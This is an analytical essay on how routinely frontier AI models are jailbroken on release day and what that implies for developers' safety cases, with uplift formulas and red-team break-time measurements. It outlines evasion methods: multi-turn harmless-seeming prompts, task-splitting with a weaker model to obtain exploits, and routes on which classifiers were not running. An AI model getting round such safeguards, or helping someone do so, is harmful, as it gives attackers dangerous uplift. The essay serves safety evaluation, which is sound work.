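# What routine release-day jailbreaks imply for deployment safety cases

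## Jailbreaks on release day and what they show

A jailbreak is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards, which are any measures that make the model harder to misuse. Security firms and hobbyists look for jailbreaks whenever a company releases a new model, and often announce one within hours or days. GPT-5 is a typical case. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, and within a day at least three groups of researchers claimed to have gotten instructions for explosive devices from it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that testers inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model.

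Developers rely on pre-release testing, and on the safeguards it probes, when they argue that a model is safe enough to release. A jailbreak on release day may undermine that argument, depending on which safeguards outsiders defeated and what they obtained from the model. News reports of jailbreaks are often vague on both points.

### Refusals, classifiers and red teams

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, including text about weapons or malware. Developers then use refusal training to make it decline requests they have ruled out. They show it many such requests and reward refusals, adjusting its parameters until it is likely to refuse anything resembling the examples. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a newer method called "safe-completion", which it says improves safety and yields more helpful answers than refusal training.

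Models learn what to refuse from training examples rather than from an explicit rule, so their refusals are less dependable on prompts far from those examples, and users can type an unlimited variety of prompts. The knowledge that the developer wants withheld is usually still in the model. Even testing a million prompts can't show with certainty how the model will respond to the next one. Training the model on the failures that testers find helps with those failures and similar ones but guarantees nothing about the rest. Researchers found the same problem in image-recognition systems in the early 2010s, when tiny changes to a picture could flip the system's answer. Better training has reduced that weakness but has not removed it.

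Some developers therefore add a classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A user who coaxes Fable 5 out of a refusal must still get past the classifier. Classifiers also learn from examples, so they have no guaranteed boundary either, but a developer can set one to block anything close to dangerous. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and accepts that some harmless requests get blocked.

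Red teams, which attack safeguards to find and measure their weaknesses, distinguish a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour or a few, from a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Sources differ on where "universal" begins. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK government's AI Security Institute attacks models from most of the leading companies, means a technique that guides a user through a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he distinguishes this from getting a model to say something toxic once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic applies the word to a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

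### The record since GPT-5

The groups that reported on GPT-5 were security companies with products to sell. Two of them got the model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by sending it a few harmless-looking messages. NeuralTrust needed three and Tenable four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5*, these attacks succeeded 89% of the time when the model had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product's operator puts before every conversation) and 43% of the time with a basic one. They succeeded 71% of the time against the older GPT-4o without a system prompt. These figures are less alarming than they look, because SPLX's scenarios also covered matters such as "business alignment", and few ordinary users use a model with no system prompt. OpenAI neither confirmed nor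 disputed the findings. Its spokesperson said that the company was continually improving its safeguards.

In the same week, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download them, so OpenAI can no longer monitor or repair them. Gülen (2025) reported in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* that a pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, broke them within hours. Pliny posted screenshots of instructions for making methamphetamine and the nerve agent VX, among other things. By Gülen's account, Pliny had done the same to nearly every major OpenAI release for about a year and a half.

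The claim about Claude Opus 4.6 was more serious, and the evidence for it was weaker. Five days after Anthropic released the model in early February 2026, AIM Intelligence, a security firm in Seoul, announced that its researchers had got past the safeguards in 30 minutes and obtained detailed instructions for producing sarin, a nerve gas, and smallpox virus. This account comes from Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions*, a post on a little-known website, and it relies on the firm's own word. It mentions no outside expert who looked at the instructions and no public reply from Anthropic. AIM Intelligence had made a similar claim about Google's Gemini 3, which according to Android Authority built its testers a website with instructions for sarin and homemade explosives. The firm's prompts and test set-up were missing in that case too,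 and Gizbot concluded that nobody could judge how serious the jailbreak was.

There is at least a published check of the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, though the developer carried it out. Anthropic released the model generally in June 2026. Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" it, in under 48 hours according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), and posted screenshots on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic examined them and gave its findings to the trade press, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models, but that the classifiers had remained in force. It also said that some of the posted outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the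 others contained general information that was already public. Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

Anthropic has an interest in that verdict, and SecurityWeek cited no independent reviewer. The security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*) also didn't distinguish between refusals and classifiers when he told his readers that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks had been broken within days. One reader replied that the vast majority of users could not do what Pliny did. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a different reported jailbreak, a narrow one, led the US government to order a suspension that took the model offline until July 1, when Anthropic restored it with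 a new classifier.

A week later, on July 8, 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. Pliny announced a jailbreak within hours, with screenshots that appeared to show prohibited material on drug production, explosives, toxins and malicious software. Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, a careful blog post from a security vendor, points out that the screenshots give neither the number of attempts nor the exact model version, so nobody can work out a success rate from them. As of July 11, Penligent could cite no independent reproduction and no full analysis from SpaceXAI.

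Reports of this kind are harder to find for the models of autumn 2026. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, the most detailed evidence comes from red teams that Anthropic itself engaged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for this model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. "Critical" roughly means a universal technique that is easy to find and turn into an attack, on a model that could help an attacker a lot. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. Its testers never got a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the key steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, tested 200 harmful or ambiguous questions with an automated attacker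 and extracted useful information on two.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 followed between September and November, and none of these launches seems to have led to a widely reported jailbreak claim in its first days. This is weak evidence that their safeguards are stronger. Someone who finds a jailbreak may report it privately, and Anthropic runs a programme that invites people to do so. Fewer people could also try to jailbreak Gemini 4. According to Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026), Google at first opened it only to "trusted" cybersecurity defenders and put off general access until it had improved the safeguards. The developers still treat jailbreaks as a current problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes material on jailbreak tests, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes material on jailbreak severity. Fable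 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the added safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone.

### Four meanings of "jailbroken"

The headline "jailbroken in hours" may mean only that the model gave one forbidden answer. A genuine screenshot is enough to prove that. A determined tester can usually get such an answer because developers do not defend every topic equally. Davies gives the example of a model that his team took roughly five hours to break on the biological requests its developer had chosen to protect, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. So safety documentation can accurately describe a model as robust on some topics even if testers post real jailbreaks on others the same day.

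A reusable technique is a bigger finding because thousands of people can copy it once one person discovers it. To establish one, a tester has to show that the method works repeatedly, on new requests and in fresh conversations. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) came close to this in May with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A jailbreak already public for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new one, and low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Release-day reports rarely provide this much evidence. Still, NeuralTrust broke GPT-5 with a method it had introduced in June, and Pliny's approach to gpt-oss resembled the one that had worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so there is good reason to think that whole families of tricks carry over from one model to the next. This does not show that any of these methods gives access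 to most of a dangerous domain, as a universal jailbreak would have to.

Useful dangerous help is an answer accurate and complete enough to bring someone closer to a weapon or an attack. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more capable of causing harm a person is with the model than without it. A recipe for a Molotov cocktail gives almost no uplift. Instructions for sarin might give a good deal, or they might contain errors that only a chemist would notice, and readers can't tell which from the reports on gpt-oss and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest rating, "informational", to a technique that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, however easily it works.

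Actual harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and carries it through. None of the release-day reports identifies a victim. There may still have been victims, since an attacker has no reason to publish screenshots, but a tester's demonstration is not evidence of harm.

| Model | One forbidden answer | Reusable technique | Useful dangerous help | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes, by three firms' accounts | In part, with methods known from other models | Not shown | None reported |
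| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Yes, in screenshots | In part, with an approach used on earlier models | Claimed, unchecked | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claimed by one firm | Not shown | Claimed, unchecked | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes, past refusals but not classifiers, by Anthropic's account | Not shown | Anthropic found none | Anthropic found no dangerous use |
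| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Apparently, in screenshots | Not shown | Unknown | None reported |

The nearly empty right-hand side of the table is poor evidence that release-day jailbreaks are mostly noise, because the testers who work longest and most systematically report that everything breaks. Davies says that his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and thinks people will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. It claims only that jailbreaks of Fable 5 should be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring should catch the successful ones quickly.

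A claim like that can be true even of a model that someone jailbroke on release day, but it is much harder to verify than a refusal, which anyone can see on the screen. A developer should defend it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. What can a developer still truthfully claim in a safety case if it expects its safeguards to break?

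## The safety argument that safeguards support

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model is too weak to give anyone dangerous help, even without safeguards. Safety researchers call this an inability case. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic makes such a case for its less capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the evidence is a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the internet but no Claude model scored 25%, and those with a version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%. Anthropic concluded that models at this level add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. A jailbreak can't weaken this argument, because it gives an attacker at most a model without safeguards, which the trial already tested.

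Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much as the internet group. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and all of the participants still made critical mistakes, but the company was no longer comfortable ruling out serious help from the model. It has since required stronger safeguards for Opus 4 and for every model of similar or greater ability. It argues that the safeguards hold back models that might otherwise be dangerous, and an easy way past the safeguards would undermine that argument.

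A jailbreak can still indirectly weaken an inability case. Someone who jailbreaks a model may get better help from it than the testers did, which would mean that the testers underestimated its capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Stronger refusals would not repair the inability case, because the model would still be more capable than its developer thought. The developer would have to replace that case with one about safeguards.

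Developers can also argue that society will cope with the misuse. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Jailbreaks do not weaken this argument either, since it assumes that some people will misuse the model.

Developers can no longer make inability cases for their strongest models in the domains that worry them most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra one level higher in cybersecurity, at "Critical". A company that rates a model this capable needs its safeguards to work.

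### An example case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out in detail what a developer in this position could argue. Its authors include Xander Davies and two of his colleagues at AISI. The paper's hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant over the internet and keeps control of the model, so it can change the safeguards or withdraw access at any time.

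The argument's top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from some class of risks above a threshold, T. The developer chooses the unit, such as deaths per year or financial damage, and aims to set T at about the risk that a less capable model would pose without safeguards. Because the claim is about expected harm, it can hold even if some misuse succeeds.

The developer then narrows the problem to one pathway to harm. Experts judge from the results of capability tests that the assistant could add serious risk only by helping novices along this pathway, such as writing a computer virus. A novice here has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The same experts write a set of harmful requests representative of what such a novice would ask. The set should cover every stage of the project in realistic proportions, and the staff who build the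 safeguards should not see it, because they might tune the safeguards to those requests alone.

A red team tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), and the developer plots each tester's answered requests against hours spent. The developer claims that its testers are more skilled on average than individual novices and at least as well equipped. To support this claim, it hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Testers may start with whichever requests look easiest, but real attackers often can't because they need the answers in a certain order.

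Further claims connect the test to the released product. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the product, the model must behave the same way in both, and the developer must not overestimate how much account bans slow an attacker down. Clymer and colleagues want every such estimate to be conservative, so that any error makes the risk look larger than it is. The developer also promises to keep the safeguards in place after release and to correct the deployment within a month if the risk heads towards T. It has calculated that even a sudden failure of all safeguards would not push the risk over T within that month.

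### What a release-day jailbreak refutes

Suppose the red team's results implied that each attacker would need hundreds of hours to evade the safeguards. Then, on release day, an outsider publishes a technique that anyone can copy in minutes, and it gets the model to answer most requests on the pathway without making the answers worse.

| Claim | Effect of the jailbreak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm stays below T | Weakens | The claim now depends on slow attackers and a quick repair |
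| Only one pathway adds serious risk | Leaves alone | This concerns what the model can do |
| The test requests are representative | Leaves alone | The technique works on the same kind of request |
| The testers are better than novices | Weakens | Novices can copy an expert |
| The estimate of evasion effort is conservative | Refutes | Attackers need minutes, and the estimate was hundreds of hours |
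| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Leaves alone | The technique exploits the safeguards |
| Risk stays below T for a month even if all safeguards fail | Leaves alone | The developer assumed a failure like this one |
| The developer corrects the deployment within a month | Leaves alone | The month has only begun |
| The safeguards stay in place | Leaves alone | Nobody has switched them off |

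The claim about the testers is still true as worded, because it compares them with novices and a jailbreaker like Pliny the Liberator is not one. But a novice who copies Pliny's prompt does not need Pliny's skill, so the comparison no longer shows how much effort an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the red team continue its work after release. Its members may search the internet for other people's jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. This updates the estimate, but only after a technique is in circulation.

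The paper gives two versions of the claim about keeping the safeguards in place. In the summary, the developer also claims that the safeguards will "maintain effectiveness" for as long as the model is available, which a universal jailbreak on release day would refute. In the full case, the developer claims only that it will keep the safeguards or improve them. A developer should use the weaker version because it can remain true after any number of jailbreaks.

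Clymer and colleagues expect people to find and share jailbreaks after release, including universal ones, because far more people can then try. Their imaginary developer never claims that jailbreaks are impossible. The safety case relies on a calculation of what happens when everything fails, which assumes that weapons projects are slow. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let a novice cause large-scale harm within a few days.

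Most of the release-day jailbreaks since GPT-5 do not change any row of the table, because nobody has shown that they unlock many requests on a dangerous pathway. AIM Intelligence's announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 would matter a great deal if someone confirmed it, because smallpox lies on the kind of pathway that Anthropic built its classifiers to block. Even then, the technique would have to work on many requests. Clymer and colleagues define a "universal jailbreak" more strictly than most, as a method that turns any question into a prompt that yields the same answer as unrestricted access would.

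### From hours of effort to expected harm

To compare a model's risk with T, the developer has to convert evasion effort into harm. Clymer and colleagues propose a set of formulas that they call an uplift model. Uplift here is an amount of expected harm per year. The developer takes the harm to expect if the safeguarded assistant is available and subtracts the harm to expect if there is no assistant:

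U = R(post) − R(none)

Both risks have the same form:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, and t is the time a person spends on an attempt. The probability density f(t) describes how willing people are to spend different amounts of time, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends t will succeed. The integral gives the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes in a year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage in a year.

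Only p differs between scenarios. It is p_none without an assistant, p_pre with an unprotected assistant, and p_post with a safeguarded one. The paper's formula for R(none) uses p_pre where the definitions require p_none. This must be a mistake, because the formula as written would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one, and uplift could never be positive however dangerous the assistant was.

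Experts estimate p_none from what they know of the threat, and p_pre with the help of capability tests. The developer then derives p_post from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of dangerous requests the attacker has had answered so far. Q is the number a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, so r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards. E(r) is the total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get those r answers. An attacker who faces safeguards therefore reaches the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but E(r) later. Some attackers give up during that delay, and in this model that is the only way safeguards reduce harm.

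### A project of 600 requests

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on E(r). A project requires 600 answers, and an attacker with an unprotected model gets 10 a day, so the project takes 60 days. Attackers must finish it to succeed. The time they are willing to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so many give up early and a few persist for very long. The share willing to invest at least t days is e^(−t/60), which is 36.8% for 60 days.

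Suppose the developer adds safeguards, and each attacker needs six hours to find a reusable jailbreak. This adds three quarters of an eight-hour day, so the project takes 60.75 days, and 36.3% are still willing to finish it. If there is no reusable jailbreak and every request takes two hours of fresh effort, the 600 requests take 1,200 hours, or 150 extra days. The project then takes 210 days, and only 3.0% are willing to finish it.

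To estimate risk from these shares, suppose 10 people start such a project each year, 2% of those who finish it succeed, and nobody could succeed without the model.

| Evasion effort | Extra days | Share willing to finish | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.8% | 0.074 |
| 6 hours, once | 0.75 | 36.3% | 0.073 |
| 50 hours, once | 6.25 | 33.1% | 0.066 |
| 33 minutes per request | 41.25 | 18.5% | 0.037 |
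| 2 hours per request | 150 | 3.0% | 0.006 |

A developer that had set T at the damage of 0.01 successes a year could release the model only if the last row applied. Whether a jailbreak can be reused matters more than how many hours it takes to find. If six hours of work on one model yield a technique that works 600 times, and two hours on another yield a single answer, the first model is about 12 times as dangerous.

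The 50-hour row matches a figure in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which says that the few testers who found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's early classifiers needed 50 hours on average. The safeguards would deter hardly anyone if every attacker could do the same. But nearly all testers failed, so this average badly understates the effort a typical person would need.

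An average can also overstate how much safeguards help. If evasion takes half of the attackers no time and the other half 300 days, the average is 150 days, as in the last row of the table. But the first half finish as often as they would without safeguards, and overall 18.5% of attackers are willing to finish instead of 3.0%. For this reason Clymer and colleagues have the developer use the full distribution of the testers' results. When someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone who reads about it can evade the safeguards without delay.

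The example also depends on how patient attackers are, because safeguards that take up time work best against people who aren't very determined. If attackers persisted for a year on average instead of 60 days, 85% would finish with an unprotected model, and 56% would still finish if every request took two hours.

### Where the assumptions give way

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formulas. They admit that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

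- Nobody causes large-scale harm without at least two weeks of work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start at an even rate.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers who face safeguards make the same requests, in the same order, as they would make of an unprotected assistant.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

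The weakest assumption is that attackers keep making the same requests even when some of them take much longer. A sensible attacker would look for those answers elsewhere. Suppose that 540 of the 600 answers are available from textbooks or an open-weight model in about the same time. The attacker then has to evade the safeguards only 60 times, which at two hours each adds 15 days rather than 150, and the share of attackers willing to finish rises from 3.0% to 28.7%. The testers who used a second, weaker model to get exploits out of Claude Fable 5.1 adapted similarly. Clymer and colleagues allow for some adaptation by letting the red team pick the easiest requests first, but their formula still adds evasion time for every request in the project. A developer could correct for this by counting only the answers that attackers can't get elsewhere.

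The assumption of a steady daily rate has a similar weakness. Someone who has a working jailbreak and expects the developer to close it soon has good reason to ask for as much as possible at once. The paper advises developers to set the daily rate at an upper bound for the whole pathway. That helps, but an attacker in a hurry might exceed any bound that seemed generous during planning.

Expected numbers add up even if the attempts are not independent, so a shared jailbreak does not invalidate the sum. It makes E(r) fall sharply for many attackers on the same day, and a developer can include this in the formula once it knows about the jailbreak. It is harder to predict whether a famous jailbreak would attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If it doubled the number of attempts, it would cancel out a safeguard that had halved the share of people willing to finish.

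A risk estimate that considers only time can be too high or too low. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and some attackers will fear that the developer will report them to the police. Both effects make the real risk smaller than the formula's estimate. But a capable assistant could also steer a novice towards a deadlier plan, which would raise D, or give people enough hope to persist for longer.

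The two-week minimum is reasonable for biological weapons but doubtful for cyberattacks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If an attack took five requests and half a day, spending two hours per request on evading the safeguards would add 10 hours, and 97% of attackers in the example would still finish. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is difficult to make when an attack needs only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

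### What Anthropic claims about jailbreaks

Anthropic published its safeguards report in May 2025, when it first released a model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 protections cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The argument resembles the example case, with the large difference that it has no threshold T. Anthropic thinks nobody can yet put a well-founded number on the risk that AI helps someone build such a weapon. Its policy requires safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, which it interprets as identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic is being honest about the state of the evidence, but outsiders can't check whether an obstacle is significant as they could check whether a threshold is met.

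The report gives one number, Anthropic's expectation that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". That is at most 37 to 73 days a year. The company therefore said in advance that anyone with a search engine might be able to bypass its strongest safeguards for more than a month of each year. A universal jailbreak on release day would have been consistent with this claim if Anthropic fixed it quickly.

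Whether such a record would be safe depends on how attackers use the model. Anthropic assumes that they need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An attacker who needed help on 60 separate days, and could get it on only one day in five to ten, would take 300 to 600 days. But if the days when help was available came in a row, 73 of them would cover the whole project. And if an attacker could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out alone, a single day of access would be enough. Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely this is. It considers sustained advice far more useful to an attacker, and it is less sure of its safeguards if that is wrong.

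Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* states that these measures do not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to keep users from extracting a common fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Many of the screenshots that circulate on release day show something Anthropic never claimed to prevent. Its safeguards report lists seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. Only three involve a universal jailbreak, which the attacker might find in public, discover alone or buy. In the other four, the attacker might abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model, use a copy that someone else stole, or piece together the answer from harmless-looking questions.

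By February 2026, Anthropic had some experience to compare with its estimate. It knew of no public universal jailbreak of its ASL-3 classifiers since May 2025, and its contractors had found none for sale, though it conceded they might have looked in the wrong places. Outside testers had privately found some, which took longer to fix than the company had hoped. It rated the resulting risk "very low but not negligible". This record covers Opus 4.6. AIM Intelligence claimed to have broken that model, but its claim does not contradict the record because the firm did not show a reusable technique.

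Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The most damaging disclosure for the safeguards case was that the company's biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000 in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The traffic was labeled for internal use, so it bypassed the classifiers without a jailbreak. Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for February from very low to low. In the example case, this failure contradicts the claim that the safeguards stay in place, which the table above marks as safe from jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a route on which they were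 not running.

He also notes that AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other channels. This is a problem for any developer that claims its testers set an upper limit on what attackers can do, because if one outside team is so far ahead of the rest, another might be ahead of AISI. He is unconvinced by Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems and that a single conversation could be enough to solve them. No trial described in these reports settles this question. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial had two days with a model, which is more than a single conversation but less than months of advice.

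For cyberattacks, Anthropic's claim is more about effort than harm. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A screenshot from Pliny can't refute this unless it shows that the classifiers failed. But the phrase leaves unclear how many hours a break would take and whether an attacker would face the difficulty once or with every request. In the 600-request example, that distinction determined whether the model was nearly unprotected or safe enough to release.

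### What OpenAI claims about jailbreaks

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI lists three claims it might make about malicious users. One is that they cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for example because the model refuses and is robust to jailbreaks. This is closer to a promise that jailbreaks will fail than anything in the example case, and a universal jailbreak on a serious pathway would refute it. Another is that if the model does help malicious users, monitoring will stop or catch them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. This claim already assumes that refusal has failed, so it can still hold after a jailbreak if the monitoring works independently and fast enough. The remaining claim is that the people with access will not use the model for severe harm, and a jailbreak does not change who has access. OpenAI offers all three as illustrations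 and does not commit to using any of them for a given model.

For each release that reaches a dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. It maps each way severe harm could occur to the safeguards against it, records how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. An internal group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership decides. If evidence later suggests that a safeguard is not working as expected, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing its judgement. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for this, whereas Anthropic gives itself 30 days to investigate and correct a serious change.

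An early critic of the framework objected in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its sections on safeguards don't address the level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment. The objection is fair for jailbreaks, because the framework requires staff to set a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard but does not specify where the threshold should lie. Clymer and colleagues don't specify where T should lie either, but a developer following their approach would at least have to name a figure, which others could then argue was too high.

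The companies also measure added risk against different baselines. Clymer and colleagues use the formula U = R(post) − R(none), which subtracts the risk in a world where nobody has released the assistant. In its 2025 report, Anthropic counted the extra harm compared with a world where attackers had only 2023 tools. OpenAI considers what other companies have already released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change and that it remains more protective than the rival. Under a moving baseline like this, a jailbreak of one company's model could count as less added risk because another company's model was easier to misuse, even though the world would be no safer.

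OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model, as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company bases this on its own tests, which included jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds, and on attacks by internal and external red teams. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and that it now believed these protections sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

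No single jailbreak could refute the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that takes 20 hours to break is more robust than one that takes two, but in the 600-request example neither would deter many people if the technique were reusable. The release depends instead on the judgement that the risk is sufficiently small, which a jailbreak could refute if it took little effort, was reusable and was relevant to serious cyberattacks. An outsider can't judge how close a particular jailbreak came without knowing how much evasion effort OpenAI was counting on, and the overview doesn't give a figure.

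## Measuring how hard safeguards are to break

Any safe will open if a burglar has enough time and the right tools, so careful buyers ask how long it will hold. In the United States, they can check its class under UL 687, a standard from the testing company UL. For class TL-15, skilled testers attack the safe with hand tools, drills and similar equipment, and it passes if they can't get in within 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe has to hold for 30 minutes against more tools, including power saws. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so a pause to change a drill bit doesn't count. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it.

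A safe's 15-minute rating would mean little without details of the attacker and tools, because a safe that resists experts with drills for 15 minutes might resist an amateur with a hammer for days. A measurement of an AI safeguard likewise has to specify the attacker, the tools, the time allowed and what counts as success. Published results usually specify only some of these.

Safes and AI models also differ in two ways. A burglar who has opened one TL-15 safe still has to drill the next, but a jailbreak that works for one user will usually work for every user of the same model. And UL's figure is a minimum, because the testers tried for 15 minutes and failed. Most break times for AI models are closer to a maximum, because they come from testers who succeeded, and someone else might find a quicker way in.

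### Hours of expert work

The most informative break times come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how long its own experts work to break a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts look for universal jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

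In its best-known comparison, AISI attacked two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get the older model to answer requests for help with biological misuse and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

Part of that difference arises because the experts attacked the older model with a public technique, and the 10 minutes don't include the time its inventor spent developing it. For the newer model, they had to develop their own attack. The comparison also rests on only one measurement per model. Still, an attacker who relied on public techniques would have found the newer model much harder to break, and AISI thinks a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

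| What AISI's experts attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A leading model, on biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later, on biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on the biological requests its developer protects | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two developers, on biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |
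| GPT-5.5, on cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, on cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The approximate figures in the middle of the table come from Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. According to the summary of his talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has downloaded a model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without classifiers. Protection can also be uneven within a single kind of misuse. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

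Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognise and resist attacks without special defences. To check this, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was weak, with GPQA scores accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents on a range of harmful requests, so its results aren't directly comparable with the break times above, but they fit AISI's view that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences. A safety case therefore can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak.

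### What the testers had to work with

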